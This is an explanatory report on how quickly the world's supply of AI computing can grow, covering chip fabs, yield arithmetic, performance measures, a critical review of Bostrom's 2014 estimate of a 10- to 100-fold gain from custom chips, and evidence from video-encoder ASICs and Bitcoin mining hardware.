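# How fast the world's supply of computing can grow: chip factories, new plants and the one-off gain from custom chips

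## The question, and what determines the supply of computing

The supply of computing is the amount of calculation that the world's chips can do in a given time. When demand jumps, chipmakers can run existing factories at full capacity and build new ones, and designers can design chips that do more calculation with the same amount of silicon. The question is how much the factories can add within about five years, and how large a one-time gain chip design can add. In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that a surge in demand from advanced AI would lead both factories and chip designers to supply more computing.

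This report looks at the medium term, roughly one to five years after demand rises. That is long enough to build and fill a chip factory, but too short to count on a new computing technology. A one-off gain, such as the gain from custom chips, is an improvement that designers can make only once for a given task and that does not compound. But companies can keep building new factories for as long as someone pays for them.

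### From a design to a data centre

Most large AI models run on AI accelerators, chips that specialise in the arithmetic of neural networks. Many accelerators are GPUs (graphics processing units), programmable chips that do many calculations in parallel. Others, such as Google's Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), are custom chips, or ASICs (application-specific integrated circuits), designed for one application or a few closely related ones. An FPGA (field-programmable gate array) has circuits that its owner can reconfigure after manufacture, and it is more efficient than a general processor but less efficient than an ASIC.

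*How AI Chips Are Made*, by Grunewald and Phenicie, describes how engineers design a chip by turning a set of requirements into an abstract model of the circuit's logic, then using software to turn that model into a physical layout. They design the chip for one process node, a generation of manufacturing technology with a name such as N5, N3 or N2. Later nodes fit more transistors into the same area. Each factory supplies the design rules for its own processes, so a customer can't simply take a finished layout to a rival with a spare production line.

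Few companies both design chips and own the factories, called fabs or plants, that make them. Nvidia, for example, sends its designs to a foundry, a company that makes chips that other companies design. The dominant foundry is Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which in 2024 had over 60 per cent of the world's contract chipmaking and 90 per cent of advanced chipmaking, according to the Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Semiconductors* (2025).

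A fab makes chips on a wafer, a silicon disc usually 300 mm across. Machines lay down a film of material, coat it with a light-sensitive chemical and print a pattern on it by shining ultraviolet light through a mask, a step called lithography. They then etch away the parts that the pattern leaves exposed. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the machines for it. The cycle repeats for each layer, over hundreds of steps in all. Every step treats the whole wafer at once, so the industry measures a fab's capacity in wafers per month, however many chips each wafer holds. Utilisation is the share of that capacity in use. A new fab's ramp is the months or years between its first wafers and full output at good yield.

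Yield is the share of dies on a wafer that work, a die being one chip cut from the wafer. It falls as dies get larger, because a larger die gives a stray particle more area to land on. The simplest model, in IEEE's *Integrated circuit yield*, is

Y = exp(−D₀ × A)

where A is the area of the die in square centimetres and D₀ is the average number of defects per square centimetre. In a teaching example from the University of Cambridge, 99.5 per cent of the square millimetres on a wafer are free of defects, and 8,910 of its 9,000 dies of 2 mm² work. At the same defect rate the formula gives dies of 800 mm², about the size of the largest accelerator dies, a yield of roughly 2 per cent. Real defects cluster, which makes the formula too pessimistic, and leading fabs are far cleaner than the one in the example. Even so, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI, puts typical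 yields at advanced nodes at 50 to 85 per cent, with the larger dies at the lower end.

Working dies then go to packaging, which once meant little more than a protective case with connectors. Accelerators need advanced packaging, which joins the logic dies that do the calculations to stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that feed them data quickly. TSMC's version is called CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate). Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make most of the HBM. A failed package also wastes the good dies and memory inside it.

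The last step is in the data centre, where an accelerator adds to the world's computing only after its owner has installed it with networking and cooling and secured about a kilowatt of electricity to run it. The supply chain's output grows only as fast as its slowest step. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) gives this as the main reason supply has trailed demand.

### The accounting identity

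Five numbers, multiplied together, give the computing that the industry adds in a year:

computing added per year = wafers × share given to AI chips × dies per wafer × yield × performance per die

"Wafers" means the number of wafers that fabs process, which is capacity times utilisation. "Yield" accounts for dies lost in packaging as well as those that fail on the wafer. Epoch AI uses the same relation in reverse to estimate how many wafers a chip designer used, dividing the number of chips the designer produced by dies per wafer, die yield and packaging yield.

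Suppose, with numbers picked for easy arithmetic, that the world's advanced fabs process one million wafers a year and that 10 per cent of them are used for AI chips. Each accelerator has a single die of 800 mm². A 300 mm wafer, less a 3 mm rim that fabs can't use, has an area of about 68,000 mm², enough in theory for 84 such dies. About 60 is more realistic, because rectangular dies don't fit neatly into a circle. At 0.05 defects per square centimetre, the yield formula gives 67 per cent, so each wafer provides 40 working dies. The 100,000 AI wafers then provide 4 million dies, and if each die does one unit of computing, the year adds 4 million units.

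| Change | Computing added in the year |
|---|---|
| None | 4 million units |
| Twice the wafers | 8 million |
| Twice AI's share (20 per cent) | 8 million |
| Ten times the performance per die | 40 million |
| All of these together | 160 million |

Doubling the number of wafers has the same effect on the total as doubling AI's share of them, but it requires building as much advanced capacity as the world already has. In this example, doubling the share cuts the supply to makers of phones, laptops and other goods by only one ninth, from 900,000 wafers to 800,000. Each further doubling takes more wafers from them, and the share cannot exceed 100 per cent, so reallocation can raise the total at most tenfold. The possible gain is much smaller where AI already takes most of the supply, as it does with HBM.

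Gains from yield are also limited, because going from 67 per cent to 100 per cent would increase the number of working dies by only half. Smaller dies can recover part of that loss. By the same formula, a 400 mm² die yields 82 per cent, and about 137 fit on a wafer, which leaves 112 working dies with as much silicon as 56 large ones. Packaging can join two small dies into one accelerator, but this adds work for the packaging line.

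The tenfold gain in performance is the largest entry in the table and needs no extra wafers, but it is also the one that doesn't repeat. In the second year the same number of wafers again adds 40 million units, so further growth has to come from the other factors or from a new advance in design.

The arithmetic so far covers only logic dies, but an accelerator also needs packaging capacity and stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The scarcest of these inputs limits the number of finished chips. If that input is memory, doubling the number of logic wafers adds unpackaged dies but no finished chips. A new design can change which input is scarcest. Nvidia's H100 has 80 gigabytes of HBM and its later B300 has 288, so the same supply of memory is enough for fewer than a third as many B300s.

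### From yearly additions to the stock

The computing available at any moment is a stock:

stock this year = stock last year − retirements + additions

Suppose the stock in the example starts at 10 million units, of which 1 million retire during the year. Normal additions would bring it to 13 million. Doubling the wafers would bring it to 17 million instead, only 31 per cent more, because older chips still make up much of the total. The tenfold gain in performance, with the normal number of wafers, would bring it to 49 million.

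Growth rates for AI computing often look inconsistent because some describe the total stock and others describe additions to it. According to Epoch AI, the stock has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, while new capacity per quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. For 2025, Epoch AI estimates that the stock tripled and that additions were 2.7 times those of 2024. If few chips retired, two thirds of the stock at the end of 2025 was less than a year old.

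Supply is growing so fast that retirements have little effect on the total, and they are hard to define. Epoch AI found that for Nvidia's V100 and later chips, the median time from a chip's release to the publication of the last frontier model trained on it was 3.9 years, but the chips stayed in wide use for other work after that.

The identity also helps to separate growth in the number of chips from improvement in each chip. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped about 65 per cent more of them in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, and the computing capacity shipped doubled. The extra units account for a factor of 1.65, which leaves a factor of about 1.2 for a shift to more powerful chips.

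### How fast each factor can move

AI's share and fab utilisation can change within months. A foundry can give one customer's wafer slots to another on the same node if the second customer has a finished design. A fab running at 80 per cent of capacity can raise output by at most a quarter before it is full. These changes still take time to reach buyers, and Epoch AI assumes a lag of 8 to 14 weeks between a finished logic wafer and the sale of the accelerator.

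Improving yield and designing chips take longer, up to a year or two. According to IEEE, the initial rise in yield after a new process is introduced takes weeks to months, but engineers keep improving yield for as long as the node is in use. CoWoS-L, the variant of TSMC's packaging that Nvidia's Blackwell chips need, started with lower yields than its predecessor. A corrected mask solved the main problem by late 2024, but Epoch AI still models CoWoS-L's 2025 yields as somewhat below those of the older variant. Grunewald and Phenicie estimate that designing a leading AI chip takes a year or longer. The first four generations of Google's TPU went into service at intervals of 27, 15 and 15 months, and designing a chip from scratch takes longer than revising one.

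New plants are the slowest way to add computing. According to the Stanford Emerging Technology Review, a fab can cost billions of dollars and take several years to build. Ramping up production then takes more time. In the first year of a surge, nearly all the extra computing therefore has to come from existing plants and from chip designs that were already well advanced.

### Four measures of performance

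"Performance per die" in the identity can mean several things, and a chip may be far ahead on one measure and ordinary on another.

A chip's peak speed is the most arithmetic it can do per second when nothing slows it down. It is measured in FLOP/s, or floating-point operations per second, where each operation is one addition or multiplication. Epoch AI's *AI chip sales* adds up different chips by converting them to H100-equivalents, the ratio of a chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers to that of an Nvidia H100. Google's TPUv7 counts as about 2.3. Halving the number of bits used for each number roughly doubles the speed. AI developers have already gone from 32 bits to 8 or 4, and Epoch AI sees little or no room to go further.

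A chip's useful speed is the speed it achieves on a real task, and memory often limits it. The relevant quantity is arithmetic intensity, which SemiAnalysis' *AI Inference Glossary* defines as the amount of arithmetic a computation does per byte it moves. For example, a chip with a peak of 1,000 trillion operations a second and memory that delivers 4 trillion bytes a second would need to do 250 operations per byte to reach its peak. On a task with 50 operations per byte, it would do 200 trillion operations a second, a fifth of its peak. A new version with ten times the peak and the same memory would be no faster on that task.

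For a language model, useful speed is usually measured in tokens (small pieces of text) per second. It depends on both the chip and how the operator runs it. Tom's Hardware explains in a report on the InferenceMax benchmark that handling many users' requests in one batch raises the total per GPU, though giving each user faster service lowers it. Useful and peak speed can diverge widely across the whole stock of chips. In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the world's capacity to run AI agents, systems that carry out tasks in many steps, had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while peak 8-bit computing had grown 2.6-fold.

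Speed per watt matters most where electricity is scarce. Nvidia's B200 of 2024 does about three times as much computation per watt as its A100 of 2020, so a data centre with a fixed power supply can do about three times the work by switching chips. Artificial Analysis combines speed per watt with useful speed in a measure called Agents per Megawatt, which is the number of coding agents a system can serve at once, at set response speeds, for each megawatt it draws.

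Speed per dollar matters most where money is short. Nvidia's P100 cost $5,700 in 2016. Its H100 cost $34,000 in 2022, six times as much, but by Epoch AI's figures it does seventeen times as much computation per dollar, which implies that it is roughly a hundred times as fast. Epoch AI calculates speed per dollar for the whole market by dividing the total performance of all the chips sold in a quarter by the total spent on them. Prices include the seller's profit, so a shortage can lower speed per dollar even while factories produce as much computing as before.

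How much a custom chip can add depends on which measure is used. A design with ten times the speed per watt but the same speed per die greatly helps a data centre that is short of power, and adds nothing where wafers are the limit. To multiply the computing supplied by a fixed number of fabs, a design has to do more useful work per die, with memory fast enough to keep up.

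## 2014: the forecast and the evidence behind it

Nick Bostrom made his forecast about chips in *Superintelligence* (2014), in a chapter on how quickly an AI might go from human-level ability to far beyond it, a transition he calls the takeoff. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes, hours or days. Bostrom thought a slow takeoff was unlikely, partly because a project with working human-level software could probably get more computing fairly easily.

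### Recalcitrance

Bostrom describes the speed of a takeoff with a short equation:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the design effort put into improving the system, weighted by the quality of that effort. The effort can come from people or from the AI itself. Recalcitrance is the system's resistance to improvement. If the effort stays the same and recalcitrance halves, the system improves twice as fast. The equation is only qualitative, as Bostrom acknowledges, because intelligence and design effort have no agreed units.

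Developers can improve a system's algorithms, the knowledge it holds or the hardware it runs on. Bostrom expected hardware's recalcitrance, or resistance to improvement, to be fairly low. More computers can run more copies of a program, and faster computers can run each copy faster. Neither requires a new idea about intelligence. So if computing is easy to add when software reaches human level, the takeoff speeds up.

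One of his worked examples gives a sense of the timescale. Suppose people outside the system supply a constant effort c, and the system's intelligence I doubles every 18 months. Constant effort produces steady doubling only if recalcitrance falls as the system improves, in proportion to 1/I, which gives

dI/dt = cI

Now let the AI add its own effort, equal to its intelligence:

dI/dt = (c + I)I

Once the AI's effort matches everyone else's (I = c), the next doubling takes 7.5 months, and the system grows a thousandfold within 18 months. Bostrom offers this as an illustration and says that many other paths are possible. A chip plant ordered at the start of those 18 months would still be under construction at the end, so his remarks about new plants matter mainly for takeoffs that last several years.

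### From buying computers to building plants

Bostrom argues that computing at first scales with money. Twice the funding buys twice as many computers, and cloud services let a project expand without waiting for deliveries. How far a project can expand this way depends on how much hardware it already uses. A million dollars could buy thousands of times more hardware for a program that runs on one PC, but expanding a program that already fills a supercomputer would cost far more.

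Prices then rise as AI uses more of the world's installed computers. Bostrom's example is a market for emulations, software copies of human brains that do paid work. Investors would bid up the price of computers until running one more copy cost about as much as that copy could earn. If a copy earns $50,000 a year and its hardware rents for $5,000 a year, competition pushes the rent towards $50,000. AI developers can still outbid other users, but each dollar buys a tenth as much computing as before.

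Over a somewhat longer period, a spike in demand raises production at existing foundries and leads companies to build new plants. Bostrom adds in brackets that customised chips might also give a one-off boost of perhaps 10 to 100 times. He puts more weight on general progress in computing, citing a version of Moore's law in which computing power per dollar doubles about every 18 months. At that rate, a tenfold gain takes about five years and a hundredfold gain about ten.

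Bostrom doesn't estimate how much the foundries or new plants would add. He says only that plants normally take several years to build, a delay he expects superintelligence to shorten. In summing up the hardware argument, he lists custom chips with extra purchases, before the methods that "take longer", which suggests he thought custom chips would be relatively quick. This looks optimistic, because Grunewald and Phenicie estimate that designing a leading AI chip takes a year or longer, and a foundry then needs spare capacity to make it.

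### Who could have built the plants

By 2014 few companies could respond to a spike in demand for the most advanced chips. Gwern Branwen collected figures on the industry in *Slowing Moore's Law*, an essay on whether governments could hold back computing by regulating chip plants. Fewer than 14 companies made most of the world's chips. Twenty manufacturers could make chips at 130 nm, an old process node, but only five could at 22 or 20 nm. Before adjusting for inflation, a new plant cost about $1.5 billion in 1998, $3 billion in 2007 and $5 billion in 2010. In 2012 the estimate for TSMC's Fab 15 was over $9 billion.

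More expensive plants don't necessarily make more expensive chips. Branwen quotes a 2003 article that put fab throughput at 40 to 50 wafers an hour, up from 20 in the early 1990s, so owners were getting more output for their money. But a company has to commit the whole cost of a plant years before it knows whether customers will want the wafers. In January 2014 Intel stopped work on Fab 42, a plant it had begun in 2011, after spending about $1 billion on construction. Only a few companies manufacture at the newest nodes, so the response to a surge in demand would depend on whether they believed it would last.

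### The evidence for 10 to 100 times

Bostrom's evidence for the custom-chip figure consists of two sentences in note 14 at the back of the book, one on a paper about simulating brains and the other on a paper about simulating the climate.

*The blue brain project* (Markram, 2006) describes a project that the Swiss university EPFL and IBM began in 2005 to simulate mammal brains in biological detail on IBM's Blue Gene/L supercomputer. Markram estimated that simulating a human brain at that level of detail would take about a million times more computing power, and he listed ways to close the gap. More efficient algorithms and simulation might reduce the requirement by a factor of 100 to 1,000. FPGAs could make the calculation up to 100 times faster, and ASICs developed from them could add another factor of 10 to 100. If the FPGAs gave the full hundredfold speedup, the combined gain would be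 a factor of 100,000 to 10 million. On that basis, Markram suggested that simulating a human brain could be possible in principle with 2006 technology.

Bostrom reports the FPGA figure accurately, but it is a guess that the paper states in one sentence, without a supporting measurement or citation. Markram did not specify how many FPGAs would replace how many processors, or what they would cost. Bostrom also left out the next sentence, on ASICs, although "customized microprocessors" describes ASICs better than FPGAs. This omission was cautious, since including both steps would have raised Markram's estimate to 1,000 to 10,000 times.

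Engineers built specialised hardware for simulating neurons before the book appeared. According to *Energy efficient brain simulator outperforms supercomputers* (2013), the Neurogrid platform could simulate a million neurons in real time. This doesn't test Markram's factor of 100, because the amount of calculation per neuron varies so much between simulations. Markram estimated that the project's Blue Gene could simulate 100,000 neurons in full detail or 100 million simple ones, a thousandfold difference on the same chips.

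In *Towards Ultra-High Resolution Models of Climate and Weather*, Wehner, Oliker and Shalf (2008) calculated how fast a computer would have to be to run a global model of the atmosphere a thousand times faster than real time, on a grid with a spacing of about 1.5 km. They counted the operations in an existing model at spacings of 200, 100 and 50 km and extrapolated. Halving the spacing gives four times as many grid points and requires time steps half as long, so the work for the main part of the model grows about eightfold. They estimated that the computer would need a sustained speed of about ten petaflops, or ten quadrillion operations a second.

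Wehner and colleagues then compared three machines, each with a peak speed of ten petaflops. One used ordinary AMD Opteron server processors. Another used the chips in Blue Gene/L, which IBM had built around low-power cores. The third used a chip that Tensilica, which sold processor-design tools, had designed and simulated. Its 32 simple cores were of the type used in phones and music players, tailored to the climate calculation.

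| Machine | Chips needed | Peak speed per chip (billion operations a second) | Power | Hardware cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMD Opteron | 890,000 | 11.2 | 179 MW | $1.8 billion |
| Blue Gene/L | 1.78 million | 5.6 | 27 MW | $2.6 billion |
| Tensilica custom chip | 116,000 | 86.4 | 2.5 MW | $75 million |

Bostrom's figures come from this comparison. The Opteron machine costs 24 times as much as the custom machine, and Blue Gene/L costs about 34 times as much. His "about two orders of magnitude" for power fits only the Opteron machine, which needs 72 times as much power as the custom machine, while Blue Gene/L needs 11 times as much.

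The cost ratios are less reliable than they look. The Opteron price came from Sun's online store and the Blue Gene price from news reports, while the custom price was Tensilica's own estimate of development and manufacturing costs. Wehner and colleagues noted that a buyer this large would get a big discount on the list prices. The Opteron total also doesn't match their stated assumptions. At $2,000 for a server with two processors, 890,000 processors would cost about $0.9 billion, half the figure in the table. But the store's $2,000 server had only one, cheaper processor. A footnote adds at least $1,220 for the right ones, which brings the total to about $1.4 billion. With these totals, the Opteron machine would cost 12 to 19 times as much as the custom one, not 24 times. Berkeley Lab, where the three researchers worked, also gave a smaller gap when it announced the study. It put the conventional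 machine at about $1 billion and 200 megawatts, and the custom one at $75 million and under 4 megawatts.

When fab capacity is the limit, the relevant comparison is speed per chip. At peak speed, one custom chip would match about 8 Opterons or 15 Blue Gene/L chips. That is a gain of roughly one order of magnitude, the low end of Bostrom's range. It would approximate the gain per wafer only if the dies were about the same size.

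Nobody had built the custom machine. Wehner and colleagues called their study "highly speculative", and their table assumes that every chip always runs at peak speed. On six existing supercomputers, the climate model had reached only 1.4 to 5.5 per cent of peak. They warned that the real cost and power consumption of all three machines would probably be 10 to 20 times higher than in the table, though they expected progress in chips to make up most of the difference by about 2011. If the custom chip fell short of its peak by the same proportion as the others, the machines' relative cost and power consumption would stay the same. A tailored processor might get closer to its peak, but they left that question open. They also thought writing software for 3.7 million cores would be very hard, and that the machine might suit only a computing centre that did little except climate and weather modelling.

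Three years later the climate computer was still a proposal. In *Hardware/Software Co-design of Global Cloud System Resolving Models*, Wehner, Oliker and colleagues (2011) raised the required speed to at least 28 petaflops and presented a "strawman" design with more than 20 million processing elements. Wehner called the work a "roadmap" in Berkeley Lab's *Supercomputers Take a Cue from Microwave Ovens* and hoped to resolve cloud systems within a decade.

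Engineers did, however, build a comparable supercomputer, Anton, for molecular dynamics, the simulation of how the atoms in a molecule move. Wehner and colleagues cited it to support their estimate that a climate computer could be running in as little as five years. Anton is better evidence than anything in note 14 that a team can take a specialised supercomputer from design to working hardware, but it doesn't support a particular figure for the gain. Five years is also no less than the time it takes to build a plant, so a developer that started designing specialised hardware only when demand surged might wait just as long for it.

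### Would developers already have used the gain?

Custom chips can speed up a takeoff only if developers haven't adopted them before it starts. In an online reading group that discussed the chapter in 2014, several participants thought developers would have done so. Designing a custom chip doesn't require human-level AI. If custom chips make AI much cheaper to run, the developers of weaker systems have good reason to order them, and the first human-level system will already be running on them. Most of the gain would then have gone into reaching human level, with little left to speed up later progress.

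Bostrom's text contains a partial answer. He considers the possibility that human-level AI depends on one key insight that programmers take a long time to find. In that case, much of the gain from custom chips could still be available when the insight came, because nobody can tailor a chip to an algorithm that hasn't been found. Similarly, he argues that if scanning the brain turns out to be the last obstacle to brain emulation, and computing is plentiful in the meantime, programmers may have had little reason to make their software efficient. A participant in the reading group defended Bostrom along the same lines, suggesting that the right algorithm might not work at all until it suddenly did, but conceded that such a jump in progress would need an explanation.

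The answer is much weaker if AI improves gradually. Companies that earn money from each version of a system will pay for chips that run it more cheaply, and those chips will also suit later versions that use similar arithmetic. Bostrom allows for a case like this. He says the benefit of buying more hardware depends on how little the project used before, and that the first human-level AI might come from a large project on expensive supercomputers that nobody could expand cheaply.

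The objection is weaker for new plants, because companies rarely build a plant years before they expect to fill it. But it does apply to spare capacity at existing foundries. If demand from weaker AI had already filled the production lines, a project that reached human-level AI would have to outbid other customers for wafers or wait for new plants to open.

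## 2009 to 2019: why custom chips are faster, and how Bitcoin mining used up the gain

Bostrom's figure for custom chips came from estimates for machines that nobody had built, though better evidence existed by the time his book appeared. A group at Stanford University had worked out where a general-purpose processor spends its energy, and Bitcoin miners had gone from ordinary processors to custom chips within four years of the currency's launch.

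Energy matters because it limits speed. Mark Horowitz, a member of the Stanford group, told a chip conference in February 2014 that the industry had hit a power limit in the mid-2000s, at around 100 watts for desktop and server chips, as Lipsky (2014), in *ISSCC Keynote*, reported. If a chip's power is fixed, then

operations per second = power ÷ energy per operation

A 100-watt chip that uses 100 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation does a trillion operations a second. At one picojoule per operation, it could do 100 trillion if it had room for enough arithmetic circuits.

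### Where the energy goes

A processor runs a program as a series of instructions, such as "add these two numbers". For each one, it fetches the instruction from memory, decodes it, collects the numbers, does the arithmetic and stores the result. It keeps the numbers in immediate use in registers, tiny memories next to the arithmetic circuits. Other numbers are in caches, which are larger memories on the same chip, or in DRAM, the main memory, on separate chips. An ASIC that does only one calculation doesn't need instructions. Its designer can wire the output of one circuit straight to the input of the next and make each circuit only as wide as the numbers require.

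In *Computing's Energy Problem (and what we can do about it)*, Horowitz (2014) gave figures for the energy that 45 nm chips use to do arithmetic and move data. *Functions to compute energy per operation on a chip*, a programmer's transcription, lists his arithmetic values, and *Data Gravity and the Energy Limits of Computation* (2026) quotes his memory values.

| Operation at 45 nm | Energy (picojoules) |
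|---|---|
| Add two 8-bit integers | 0.03 |
| Add two 32-bit integers | 0.1 |
| Multiply two 8-bit integers | 0.2 |
| Add two 32-bit floating-point numbers | 0.9 |
| Multiply two 32-bit floating-point numbers | 3.7 |
| Access a cache | 10 to 100 |
| Access 64 bits in DRAM | 1,300 to 2,600 |

Using more precision than a calculation needs wastes energy. A 32-bit floating-point multiplication takes about 18 times as much energy as an 8-bit multiplication. But a DRAM access takes at least 350 times as much energy as the floating-point multiplication.

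The table leaves out the energy used to handle instructions. *Understanding Sources of Inefficiency in General-Purpose Chips* (Hameed, Qadeer and colleagues, 2011) found that a simple processor at 90 nm used about 140 picojoules per instruction. Halving that figure gives an assumed 70 picojoules per instruction at 45 nm, including the arithmetic.

The basic step in multiplying matrices is to multiply two numbers and add the result to a running total. On the simple processor, the two instructions for this step use 140 picojoules, of which only 4.6 go on arithmetic. A designer can reduce the energy used by having one instruction trigger 100 such steps, then by switching to 8-bit multiplication with a 32-bit total, and finally by removing instructions altogether.

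| Design | Energy per step, numbers already on the chip | Energy per step, one new number from DRAM |
|---|---|---|
| Simple processor, 32-bit floating point | 140 pJ | 790 pJ |
| One instruction for every 100 steps | 5.3 pJ | 655 pJ |
| The same, with 8-bit multiplication | 1.0 pJ | 164 pJ |
| Fixed circuit without instructions | 0.3 pJ | 163 pJ |

When the numbers are already on the chip, the fixed circuit uses about 470 times less energy than the processor. If every step needs a new number from DRAM, the fixed circuit uses only about five times less energy, and most of that saving comes from fetching 8 bits instead of 32.

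The factor of 470 is too generous, because it ignores the energy needed to move data around inside the chip. Pedram, Richardson and colleagues (2016), in *Dark Memory and Accelerator-Rich System Optimization in the Dark Silicon Era*, a paper that Horowitz co-wrote, put one access to a 16-word register store at 0.12 picojoules. An addition reads two numbers and writes one, so its three accesses take 0.36 picojoules, twice the 0.18 that they give for a 16-bit addition. (Their figure for an addition is higher than Horowitz's.)

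Smaller transistors have cut the energy needed for arithmetic, but not the energy needed to read from DRAM. According to *Data Gravity and the Energy Limits of Computation*, a 32-bit floating-point operation fell from 3.7 picojoules at 45 nm to 1.31 at 7 nm, while a DRAM access stayed at about 1,300. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (2023) gives a much lower figure for DRAM, about 5 picojoules per bit, but it puts a 16-bit floating-point operation at only 0.15. On those figures, reading a 16-bit number from DRAM would still take over 500 times as much energy as doing one operation on it.

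Programmers can avoid much of this cost by reusing data. Pedram and colleagues give the example of multiplying two matrices with n rows and n columns, which takes 2n³ operations. A simple program rereads one whole matrix for each row of the answer, so it needs about n³ accesses to DRAM. If the program instead works on blocks of b × b numbers that fit on the chip, it needs only

2n³/b + 2n²

accesses. For n = 10,000 and b = 100, that is about 20 billion accesses instead of a trillion, or roughly 100 operations for each number moved. A custom chip can give a large gain on a task like this, because most of the energy goes on things that its designer can change.

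### Customising a video encoder

Hameed and colleagues, who first presented their study in 2010, tested how much of the gap between a processor and an ASIC each kind of customisation could close. They chose a program that compresses high-definition video into the H.264 format, because companies already made ASICs for this. They started with a design that used four simple processors from Tensilica, the company behind the custom chip in Wehner's climate study. To match the ASIC's speed, general-purpose hardware of this kind needed about 500 times the energy per frame and 500 times the chip area.

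The area gap depends heavily on which processor the ASIC is compared with. Hameed and colleagues also gave figures for an Intel Pentium 4 running highly optimised software. Scaled to high definition, the figures were 2,023 millijoules per frame for the Pentium and 4 for the ASIC, again a factor of about 500. But the Pentium encoded 11 frames a second with 122 mm² of silicon and the ASIC encoded 30 with 8 mm², so the ASIC encoded only about 42 times as many frames per unit of area, the measure that matters when wafers are scarce. The Intel software also took shortcuts that made its compression 20 per cent less efficient.

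Most of the encoder's work is motion search, which finds the closest match for each block of pixels in an earlier frame, first to the nearest pixel and then to a quarter of a pixel. This search took 92 per cent of the energy on the four processors. The final stage, CABAC, which packs the results into as few bits as possible, took 1.7 per cent.

Removing instruction fetching and decoding would have improved efficiency by less than a third. Even removing everything except the arithmetic units would have improved it only 20-fold. The ASIC's 500-fold advantage therefore also depended on simpler arithmetic circuits, matched to numbers of 8 to 16 bits.

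Hameed and colleagues first added features that are useful in many programs. They let one instruction work on 8 to 18 numbers at once, let the processor issue two or three instructions together, and merged common sequences of instructions into one. The encoder became 14 times faster and 10 times more efficient. It still used 50 times as much energy as the ASIC, and about 90 per cent of that energy was overhead.

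They then designed circuits for each part of the algorithm, and the program controlled these circuits with what they called "magic" instructions. For motion search, an array of 16 × 16 units compared 256 pixels in one clock cycle. Special registers fed every unit at once and could shift the whole comparison image in one cycle, so the chip loaded each pixel once and used it many times. Motion search to the nearest pixel became 200 to 300 times faster and more efficient than on the original processors.

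| Design | Efficiency compared with the original | Energy compared with the ASIC |
|---|---|---|
| Four simple processors | 1 | 500 times |
| With general parallel features | 10 | 50 times |
| With circuits for this algorithm | 160 to 170 | 3 times |

The final design matched the ASIC's speed in a similar area. But the last factor of 16 or so came from two or three special units for each part of H.264, and a different algorithm would have needed different ones. Hameed and colleagues also warned against expecting the same gain elsewhere. Floating-point operations use about ten times as much energy as the small integer operations in video, so overhead is a smaller share of the total energy, and a processor with ten floating-point units side by side is already close to the best possible efficiency. An ASIC and a processor would use similar amounts of energy to run a program that spends most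 of it on memory.

### How the unimproved part limits the gain

Suppose a custom chip speeds up a fraction f of a job by a factor of g and leaves the rest unchanged. If the job used to take one hour, it now takes (1 − f) + f/g hours, so

total gain = 1 ÷ ((1 − f) + f/g)

Engineers call this Amdahl's law. It also works for energy, with f as the share of the energy that the improved part used before.

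| Speed-up of the improved part (g) | Total gain if f = 0.9 | Total gain if f = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.3 | 9.2 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 9.9 | 91 |
| Unlimited | 10 | 100 |

A custom chip has to take over more than 90 per cent of the work to gain a factor of 10, the low end of Bostrom's range, and more than 99 per cent to gain a factor of 100.

CABAC used little of the encoder's energy, but without changes to it, the encoder could never have become more than 59 times as efficient. CABAC works through its data one piece at a time, with many branches, so wide parallel circuits didn't help. Hameed and colleagues had to rewrite its main loop and add special storage, which made it 8 times as efficient. The encoder as a whole became 170 times as efficient, so by the formula, the other stages must have become about 260 times as efficient on average.

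Memory is a much larger obstacle on most computers. Pedram and colleagues report that accelerators improve efficiency by 10 to 1,000 times for some applications. But they estimate that memory uses well over half of a typical processor system's power, so a better arithmetic unit alone would improve the system's efficiency by less than a factor of two.

### From processors to Bitcoin ASICs

Mining Bitcoin, a digital currency that went live in January 2009, avoids nearly all of these obstacles. A miner takes a block of transactions, adds a trial number and puts the block's header twice through SHA-256, a fixed mathematical function. If the result, called a hash, is below a target, the miner earns new bitcoins. If not, the miner changes the trial number and tries again. Each trial is independent and takes a few thousand simple integer operations and almost no memory, so f in Amdahl's formula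 is very close to 1.

Miners also had a strong reason to keep upgrading. The network adjusts the target so that somebody succeeds about every ten minutes, however much hardware is running. A miner with faster hardware therefore wins a larger share of a fixed reward, and everyone else's share shrinks. *Bitcoin and The Age of Bespoke Silicon* (Taylor, 2013) describes how early users organised and paid for a new hardware industry themselves.

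*The Evolution of Bitcoin Hardware* (Taylor, 2017) gives the speed, power and date of each generation. The table below converts these figures to speed per chip and hashes per joule.

| Hardware | When miners adopted it | Million hashes per second, per chip | Million hashes per joule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-core Intel processor | Processors from January 2009 | 33 | see below |
| AMD 7970 GPU, 28 nm | GPUs from September 2010 | 675 | 3.4 |
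| Xilinx FPGA | June 2011 | 215 | 22 |
| ASICMiner ASIC, 130 nm | January 2013 | 330 | 132 |
| BitFury ASIC, 55 nm | Mid-2013 | 2,500 | 1,250 |
| Bitmain ASIC, 16 nm | 16 nm from mid-2015 | 71,000 | 10,200 |

Taylor doesn't give the processor's power. IEEE Spectrum's *The Ridiculous Amount of Energy It Takes to Run Bitcoin* quotes an estimate that state-of-the-art ASICs use a millionth as much energy per hash as a 2009 processor. If that applies to the Bitmain chip, the old processor computed roughly 10,000 hashes per joule. The millionfold gain comes from both better design and many years of progress in transistors.

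Miners needed only new software to use GPUs. They bought graphics cards made for games, hung five of them above a cheap motherboard and got about 20 times the speed of a good processor from each card. One FPGA was about 6.5 times as fast as the six-core processor, but less than a third as fast as the GPU. That was far below the hundredfold speedup that Markram had guessed for brain simulation, though the two tasks are very different. A board with four FPGAs cost nearly twice as much as a GPU for the same speed, but it used so much less electricity that the savings covered the difference in price after a year or two.

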